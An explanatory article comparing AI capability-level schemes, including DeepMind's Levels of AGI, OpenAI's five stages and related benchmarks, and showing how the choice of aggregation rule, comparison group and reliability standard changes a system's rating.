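# What AI capability-level schemes measure, and where they disagree

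## What a capability level is and what it can measure

A capability level is a named or numbered stage in a scheme for sorting artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have drawn up many such schemes that measure different things. Level 3 may describe how well a system performs, how little a person supervises it, or how heavily its developer guards it. Two schemes can therefore correctly give the same system different numbers.

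One reason to sort systems into levels is to describe progress. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed levels because the field's usual goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a single threshold, which a system reaches when it is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Intermediate levels let people compare models that fall short of it. Levels also help a developer or regulator decide when safeguards are due, since a company can commit to tighter security at a given level before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Finally, they can show users who is in charge. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the well-known levels for self-driving cars, lists clarifying the human driver's role first among its purposes.

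The practice of assigning levels is older than current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

### Four dimensions

Most schemes rank some mixture of performance, generality, autonomy and impact.

Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people, and the result depends heavily on which people. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults and not with the whole population. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do at a given standard. It can't be measured until that standard is fixed, because the same system is more general under a lower standard. The chess program Stockfish beats every human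 player but does nothing else, so it ranks at the top for performance and near the bottom for generality.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks it by the role left to the user, and argues that it is a choice developers make, not just a by-product of skill. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so its autonomy is high although it can do very little. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has less autonomy.

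*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, gives each agent one level for what it can do alone and another for what the organisation permits. An employee, similarly, may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature first. Managers choose a permitted level no higher than the capability level by weighing the possible consequences, who would be accountable, and whether an action can be undone. For example, a programmer can reverse a coding agent's change to a software repository, but nobody can reliably reverse a command that an agent has sent to an industrial chemical process.

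Autonomy and performance are easier to separate in definitions than in tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a published autonomy score may actually measure performance. The two are also linked. Morris and colleagues argue that better performance makes more autonomous uses practical, though designers can still choose less autonomy than the system could support.

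Impact is what a system's use changes in the world, including the severity of harm it could help cause. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks researchers to report a scientific system's autonomy separately from its capability, its generality, the importance of its discoveries and the possible consequences of its failure or misuse. The last two are aspects of impact, which can be low in a highly autonomous system and high in one with little autonomy. For example, a robotic laboratory might run unattended for months and find nothing of interest, while a chatbot that only responds to questions might supply the one step that a would-be poisoner was missing.

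### The unit rated

A level also has to apply to something, here called the unit rated. This may be a model, a product built on the model, a way of using it, or a set of safeguards. The unit is easy to confuse in cars, for example, because one vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 automated parking. SAE International therefore applies the level to whichever feature is engaged, and discourages calling the vehicle itself "automated" or "autonomous".

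The same gap exists between what an AI model can do and what its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert", but thought it might in practice be only "Competent", one level lower, because most people could not write the prompts needed to get its best results. The lower rating describes the model together with its interface and an ordinary user, rather than the model alone.

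### Descriptive scales and thresholds

A descriptive scale assigns a system to a level without requiring any action. The driving levels are descriptive. The document that defines them "imposes no requirements", and SAE International warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it misses the definition of Level 4. A threshold is a defined point that, once reached, calls for a response such as stronger safeguards. Frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI developers link dangerous capabilities to protective measures, rely mainly on thresholds.

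*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks register autonomy only where it becomes dangerous and don't grade it below that point. Two models under the same threshold therefore look alike, even if one is much closer to it. This is acceptable in a policy meant to trigger safeguards, but it makes the policy a poor record of progress. A higher score on a descriptive scale, by contrast, has no consequences unless someone attaches a duty to it. SAE International observes that some US state laws, for example, define "autonomous" as roughly Level 3 and above, which makes that level a legal threshold.

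### Driving levels and biosafety levels

AI capability-level schemes have borrowed from two older schemes. The first is the SAE scale, which divides driving into parts and records whether the human driver or the system does each one.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
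| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Any that a typical skilled driver could manage |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places for which a manufacturer designed the feature. SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate questions, who drives and under what conditions, into one scale for simplicity. A higher level therefore does not necessarily mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads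 is much harder to build.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on test results. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively determine a feature's level. A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if the person who should stay ready to take over falls asleep, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver sits at the wheel.

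Several AI schemes are modeled on the driving levels. Morris and colleagues cite them as their precedent, and *Defining AI Agents* records that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted them to AI agents in 2025. Zheng and colleagues complain that such analogies often merge what a system can do with what people allow it to do. This problem comes mainly from the AI schemes, since the driving levels don't rank skill or merit.

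Biosafety levels, the second model, rank the precautions a laboratory takes. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US government's office for health emergencies, describes four. At level 1, staff study microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and need no special equipment. Level 2 adds precautions such as eyewash stations, doors that close and lock automatically, and access to equipment for decontaminating waste. At level 3, where the microbes could kill if inhaled, staff work in cabinets or sealed enclosures, and the ventilation draws air in from the corridors. A level 4 laboratory is in an isolated zone, and its staff use specialised cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

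The risk of working with a microbe depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as on the microbe itself. The World Health Organization (WHO) used to sort microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. Its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) blames that arrangement for the misconception that a microbe's risk group corresponds directly to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO now starts from a risk assessment and divides precautions into core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment. The same pathogen can therefore require different precautions for different work. For example, WHO (2021) notes that people carry out rapid tests for the COVID-19 virus outside laboratories, while growing the virus requires heightened control measures.

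At higher levels of the driving scale, people hand over more of the work, while at higher levels of the laboratory scale, they add more protection. AI schemes modeled on these scales differ in the same way. A scheme based on user roles, such as Feng and colleagues', rates a way of using a system. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which were inspired by biosafety levels, have referred to sets of safeguards since October 2024. A powerful model that is kept behind heavy security and may act only with approval at each step would rate high on a laboratory-style scale and low on a driving-style one.

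### Turning many results into one level

A single ladder of capability levels reduces a general-purpose AI system's many test results to one position. Suppose system A performs at the 99th percentile of people on one of ten tasks and at the 30th on the other nine, while system B performs at the 55th on all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 99 | 55 | A |
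| Average | 36.9 | 55 | B |
| Worst result | 30 | 55 | B |

A's average is (99 + 9 × 30) ÷ 10 = 36.9. Both rankings are valid. An employer who wants help with all ten tasks should prefer B. A safety team should worry about A if its one strong task is designing toxins, even though it is weak at the other nine. A single ladder built from several measurements needs a rule for combining them, and the rule should suit the decision the level is meant to inform.

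The average and the worst result belong to one family of rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, writes it, for scores s₁ to sₙ, as

M = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p),

where the exponent p controls how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, at −1 the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the worst score. System A scores 36.9, 33.8, 32.2 and 30 under these four rules, and B scores 55 under all of them. Exponents above 1 reward peaks instead, and A overtakes B somewhere between p = 3 and p = 4.

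The effect can be larger with real systems. Fourati took scores in ten areas of ability that Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The ordinary average was 58%, but the geometric mean was 16% and the harmonic mean rounded to zero, because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16% is partly an artefact of Fourati replacing that zero with a tiny constant, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero. Strict rules expose a missing ability that an average hides, but they can also remove nearly all the credit for other abilities. Fourati's compromise, which averages the results for exponents from −1 to 1, put GPT-5 at 24%.

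A similar choice arises within a single task, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put easy questions to 18 models six times each. For a model that gets five of the six right, the chance of success on a single try is 83%. Draw four of those six answers at random and at least one is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only 33%. The researchers grouped their questions into sets of four close variants, and the best five models scored as follows:

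- 96% to 98% on a single try at one question
- 100% when one success in sixteen tries across a set was enough
- 85.8%, on average, when all sixteen had to succeed

These figures overstate how often the models get easy questions wrong in general, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they had one try at each and were not tested against the sixteen-try standard. Still, a scheme that credits a model with whatever it can do once may rate it much higher than a scheme that counts only what it does every time.

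Levels are ordinal whatever rule produces them, meaning that they give an order but no distances. The gap between 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between 3 and 4. On the driving scale, the system takes over watching the road at level 3 and handling its own failures at level 4, and there is no common unit for the two. SAE International forbids fractions such as 2.5 and calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" because a higher one is not necessarily better. The time needed to move up a level can also vary. Morris and colleagues expect that a system able to learn new skills could reach its next level unusually fast. Percentiles also lack distances, since they only rank people. Moving from the 98th to the 99th may take far more added skill than moving from the 54th to the 55th, but system A's average of 36.9 counts those two steps as equal.

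## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a descriptive scale that ranks systems by performance and generality. The conference version of their paper is Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' *Position* (2024). The paper starts from nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI, which differ on what a system must do and whether any system already does it. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots already qualified because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet qualify.

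### Six principles

From this comparison they drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, whatever process it uses. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Measure generality and performance together.
3. Count cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add generality, but AGI does not require them.
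4. Ask whether a system could do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work on them.
5. Test realistic tasks that people value, even where these are harder to score than standard benchmarks.
6. Mark the stages on the way to AGI as well as the endpoint.

### The matrix

"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by six levels of performance and two levels of generality, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's examples are systems that existed in 2023.

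| Level | Performance | Narrow examples, 2023 | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
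| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

These placements are now out of date. "Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots, as of September 2023, Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. By November 2026, Kelly and colleagues could cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

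Some arguments about whether AGI exists arise partly because people who agree on what a model can do place the threshold for AGI at different levels. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI, OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, and most of the others to Competent AGI.

The columns are cruder. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the matrix treats generality as binary, and they propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. For instance, a system that handles law, accounting and programming but can't interpret a picture fits neither column well.

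### How many tasks make "most"

To reach a level, a general system must perform at that level or better on "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults in ten domains: 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 70, 55, 40, 20 and 10. It reaches the 50th percentile in seven domains and the 90th in five. Because the scores are in descending order, a rule that requires success in five domains depends on the fifth score, one that requires six depends on the sixth, and so on.

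| Domains required | Deciding score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| At least half (5) | 90 | Expert |
| More than half (6) | 70 | Competent |
| At least 80% (8) | 40 | Emerging |
| At least 90% (9) | 20 | Emerging |
| All (10) | 10 | Emerging |

"At least half" and "more than half" differ by a single domain, but that difference moves the system a whole level. The levels in the last three rows depend on the assumption that even the weakest score matches an unskilled person's.

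Morris and colleagues' text supports more than one row of this table. They write of "most tasks", and say that a system that passes the majority of a suitable benchmark has, for practical purposes, the generality of that level. But they also expect the right proportion to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They mention 90% as an example of a possible rule without adopting it, and call the proportion an open research question. Until that is settled, the system above could be Emerging, Competent or Expert.

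### Which tasks, and which people

The rating depends on the list of domains as much as on the proportion required. Suppose a tester splits mathematics, one of the domains at the 99th percentile, into algebra and geometry, and the same system scores at the 99th percentile in each. Six of eleven domains now reach the 90th percentile, so the system is Expert even under the "more than half" rule. If the tester instead splits the weakest domain in two, only five of eleven reach the 90th percentile, and the same system is Competent under both rules.

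Some tasks might also be compulsory. Morris and colleagues emphasize the ability to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use, but they leave open whether a system must pass learning tasks to reach a given level. If it must, and learning were the example system's worst domain, the system could not be rated above Emerging, however well it scored in the other nine.

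"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living" benchmark but does not propose a specific one. Testers would keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that people would have to judge. This would make it harder to build a system that passes only the known tests, but a system's level could then fall because the test had changed.

A system's level can also depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose one adult in five can program, and a system outperforms half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers, which makes it Competent. If it is compared with all adults, it also outperforms the 80% who can't program, which puts it at the 90th percentile and makes it Expert. Morris and colleagues use the harder comparison, with people who have the skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, proposes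 a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. That sample is easier to outperform at specialist work, so percentiles from the two papers aren't interchangeable.

### Succeeding once or every time

A system's percentile also depends on how often it must succeed. Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance but do not specify a number of attempts. Kelly and colleagues built a benchmark of easy questions to measure reliability and showed how far scores fall when a model must succeed every time.

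The researchers collected elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to defeat at least one model, be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. The researchers then kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. The exam has 544 questions in 136 sets, each containing a question and three close variants.

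If a model gets c of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is C(c,4) ÷ C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a set is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that gets every try right on three questions and one try wrong on the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × (5 ÷ 15), or 33%, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers its score for that set by two-thirds.

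| Model | Single try | All sixteen tries in a set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last of these models differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries must succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its single-try rate would have given a consistent score of only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model always fails and half to questions that it sometimes gets right. Users can learn to avoid the questions that a model always fails, but they get no warning before it fails one that it sometimes gets right.

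People would also find it hard to be consistent. Someone who matched the human volunteers' 90.8% and made errors at random would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. A scheme that requires consistency from models therefore needs to test people the same way, or its percentiles will compare a model's worst performance with a person's typical performance.

The mix of questions also affects the comparison with people. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the order was reversed for models. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, so an exam with fewer pictures would have made the models look better compared with people.

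The score also depends on how long the model reasons and how refusals are counted. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistent score was 35.3% when it reasoned briefly and 67.6% when it reasoned at length, so a level needs to specify the reasoning setting. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points, although a refusal is evidence of what a model tends to do and only weak evidence of what it can do.

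### Capability rather than deployment

Morris and colleagues give practical reasons for rating systems by what they could do. If AGI required a system to have replaced a certain share of workers, then laws, social attitudes or a developer's own caution could keep a system from qualifying, however capable it was. Developers would also have to release a system to find out its level. Under a capability standard, researchers can test for dangerous skills, such as deception, in an isolated environment without releasing the system.

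In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) add that measures based on actual use lag behind the technology. These measures are also unstable, because the economic value of a task changes with time and place, and AI itself may change it.

One objection to capability ratings is that they can overstate what users get, as DALL-E 2's "Expert" rating did. Morris and colleagues therefore want tests to approximate real use, which is in tension with their preference for rating potential over deployment. As a compromise, they use a separate table of autonomy levels to address how much to delegate to a system.

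A model's potential is also hard to rate because it depends on the software around the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone using a scheme that rates potential has to choose between these scores.

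Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward implication that a model would become more intelligent when it got better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues want people in the comparison group to have the same tools, and developers to test a system separately for each real use before relying on it.

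### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of "most" by requiring full marks in all ten of its domains. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and gives such an AI a score of 100%. The domains, worth ten points each, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

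| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(Fourati's calculations used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.)

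Each domain is divided into narrower abilities. In memory retrieval, for example, a model can earn up to six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for avoiding made-up facts. GPT-5 earned four points for the first and none for the second. Memory storage includes tasks such as recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the exam, but two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

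The points measure the share of tasks solved, so they do not convert into Morris and colleagues' percentiles. Still, GPT-5's profile raises the same problem as the worked example. It earned at least half the points in five of the ten domains, so whether it had passed "most" of them would again depend on whether "most" includes exactly half.

The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything new, a form of amnesia that would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Their equal weights favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would still get nine points from speed, although it is doubtful that anything unable to retain new information is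 generally intelligent. He also objects that the framework tests a system only once.

A profile can mislead when one ability covers for another. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by feeding a model very long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that long documents in particular are expensive to process and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues' first principle is closer to the view that a workaround is good enough if it gets the task done. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

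Hendrycks and colleagues' project site lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the framework has no official score for a 2026 model. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the framework, gives a 50% chance that the best score will reach 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that it will by the end of 2030.

### Google DeepMind's later work

Google DeepMind's later framework also requires a system to perform well in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the system and people the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions,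 and plot the system's percentile in each.

The paper highlights systems above the human median in all ten faculties and systems at the 99th percentile in all ten. A system below the median in even one has "significant cognitive weaknesses". The worked example would fall into that group because it is below the median in three domains, although it is Expert under the most generous reading of the 2023 scheme. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet established how a weakness in a particular faculty affects practical work, so it is hard to know whether one low score should be enough to classify a system this way.

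No one can yet apply the framework in full. Its three published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

Morris, Altman and colleagues make the change of rule explicit for the original levels too: a model's "floor" of general capability determines its level, and its strengths are spikes above the floor. To describe the spikes, they first measure how far a model's score x on each task lies from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ:

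z = (x − μ) ÷ σ.

Each z-score is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill cannot outweigh the rest. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the model's capped z-scores. A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything scores zero.

Their example uses two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles where the human average was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 points, which gives a z-score of −1.02. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, which lowered the index from 1.50 to 0.91. If human scores follow a bell curve, the weaker result rose from about the 15th percentile to the 68th. Judged by its weaker result on these two tests alone, Gemini went from Emerging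 to Competent, while its mathematics result stayed at Expert. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer the figures only to show the method, and two tests are far too few to place a model.

None of the eight original authors appears to have assigned a level to a 2026 model, and a September 2025 revision of their paper still shows the 2023 placements. Shane Legg, one of the eight and a co-founder of DeepMind, came closest in September 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that GPT-6 Astra had opened the AGI era. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Legg thought it too early to say that AGI had arrived and judged that Astra did not meet even OpenAI's definition. Legg was not using the paper's matrix. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his own, shorter scale. Minimal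 AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond both.

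## OpenAI's five stages, from chatbots to organizations

OpenAI's scale measures AI progress by kind of system rather than by percentile. The company showed it to staff on July 9, 2024, and PYMNTS dates the first press report to July 11. The public knows the scale only from press reports and brief company remarks. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), OpenAI posted on X on July 23 that it was "developing levels" to track progress and would share more soon.

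Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes an OpenAI document, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* adds details from a company spokesperson.

| Stage | Wording in OpenAI's document | Detail from Bloomberg | What sets the stage apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The AI available in July 2024 | Interface |
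| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | Performance |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts for several days on a user's behalf | Autonomy |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations | Novelty of output |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced stage | Scale of work replaced |

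OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2.

The two versions set different bars for stages 3 and 4. A chatbot that books a restaurant table has taken an action but has not worked for several days. A program that suggests a useful experiment has aided in invention, though a scientist may still have to do the inventing. The date at which AI reached either stage therefore depends on the wording used.

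### A different dimension at each stage

Each row of Google DeepMind's matrix represents higher performance than the last, but OpenAI's stages measure different things, so a system can improve enormously without moving up a stage. A model that solves harder and harder problems remains a reasoner until its developer gives it a way to act. The developer could also turn a fairly weak reasoner into an agent by connecting it to a web browser and letting it run.

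The definitions set no standard for generality, such as how many fields a reasoner must master or how many kinds of job an agent must do. They also don't specify how often a system must succeed. Axios points out that the scale has no level for AI that acts on its own initiative, since an agent works on a user's behalf, and suspects that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI.

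The definitions don't require an AI to reach one stage before the next. Many people can run errands for days but can't solve doctoral-level problems, and many taxi companies and grocery stores employ nobody with a doctorate and invent nothing. An AI that could do the work of such a company might reach stage 5 without passing through stages 2 and 4.

### Human-level AI or superintelligence

The upper stages of the scale may describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg's headline presented the scale as progress toward "human-level" problem solving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. It could do this by thinking like a person but much faster, by thinking far better, or by combining many lesser minds into a more capable whole. A reasoner already works faster than a person with a doctorate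 and remembers facts from far more fields. An innovator that made discoveries no person could make would be thinking better, and an AI organization might combine many minds.

But the definitions don't require that much. A laboratory assistant aids in invention. A bakery is an organization, so software that did its office work as well as its staff would satisfy a literal reading of stage 5 without outperforming the best human minds at anything. OpenAI's charter defines AGI broadly enough that a top stage beyond any one person's ability would also fit the definition.

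This reply is weaker in practice, because developers can copy software and run it quickly. AI that did the work of one good research laboratory could soon do the work of a thousand. Whether stage 5 amounts to superintelligence depends on which organization the AI replaces, how fast it runs and how many copies there are, and the scale specifies none of these.

OpenAI's scale also leaves out the terms AGI and superintelligence. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) suggests that the vagueness may have been deliberate, since declaring AGI had commercial consequences. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology covered only earlier systems. That motive has since weakened, because the AGI clause in the companies' agreement appeared to end on April 27, 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the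 now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

### Stage-four work before stage three is complete

By late 2026 AI was doing the work of stage 4, even by Bloomberg's stricter wording. On December 2 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself, and Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no. In October Anthropic had published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic reported that an internal model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

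Paid work is a better test of stage 3. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and audio production. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and a human professional's finished work. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

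An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's work, each taking the position of a reasonable client, and give it one of three ratings:

1. Worse than the professional's work, and not acceptable to the client
2. As good at meeting the brief, and acceptable
3. Acceptable, and better overall than the professional's work

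The evaluators decide by majority, and the "automation rate" is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when almost every project fails, and the researchers expect it to decline as the agents' work becomes more complex.

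The automation rate counts a $50 job the same as a $10,000 one. Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the jobs it completed were cheaper than average. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole set when a buyer chooses the cheapest acceptable method for each project:

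autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs).

If three projects cost $200 each and an agent completes one of them acceptably for $10, the total falls from $600 to $410, and autoflation is 32%.

The best automation rate has risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that it reached 15.8% in July 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its drafts.

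Models also fall well short on other tests of professional work. The best model passed 45.9% of the 122 long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

A later stage can therefore begin before an earlier one is complete. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, for example, solved two open problems in black hole physics, yet the model failed more than half of the freelance projects. If a stage begins with a system's first success, OpenAI's order is easier to defend, since agents were completing a few freelance projects one year before the mathematical results of late 2026. But even then, the order is doubtful under the looser wording of stage 4, because AlphaFold, a program that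 predicts protein shapes, was aiding scientists before ChatGPT existed.

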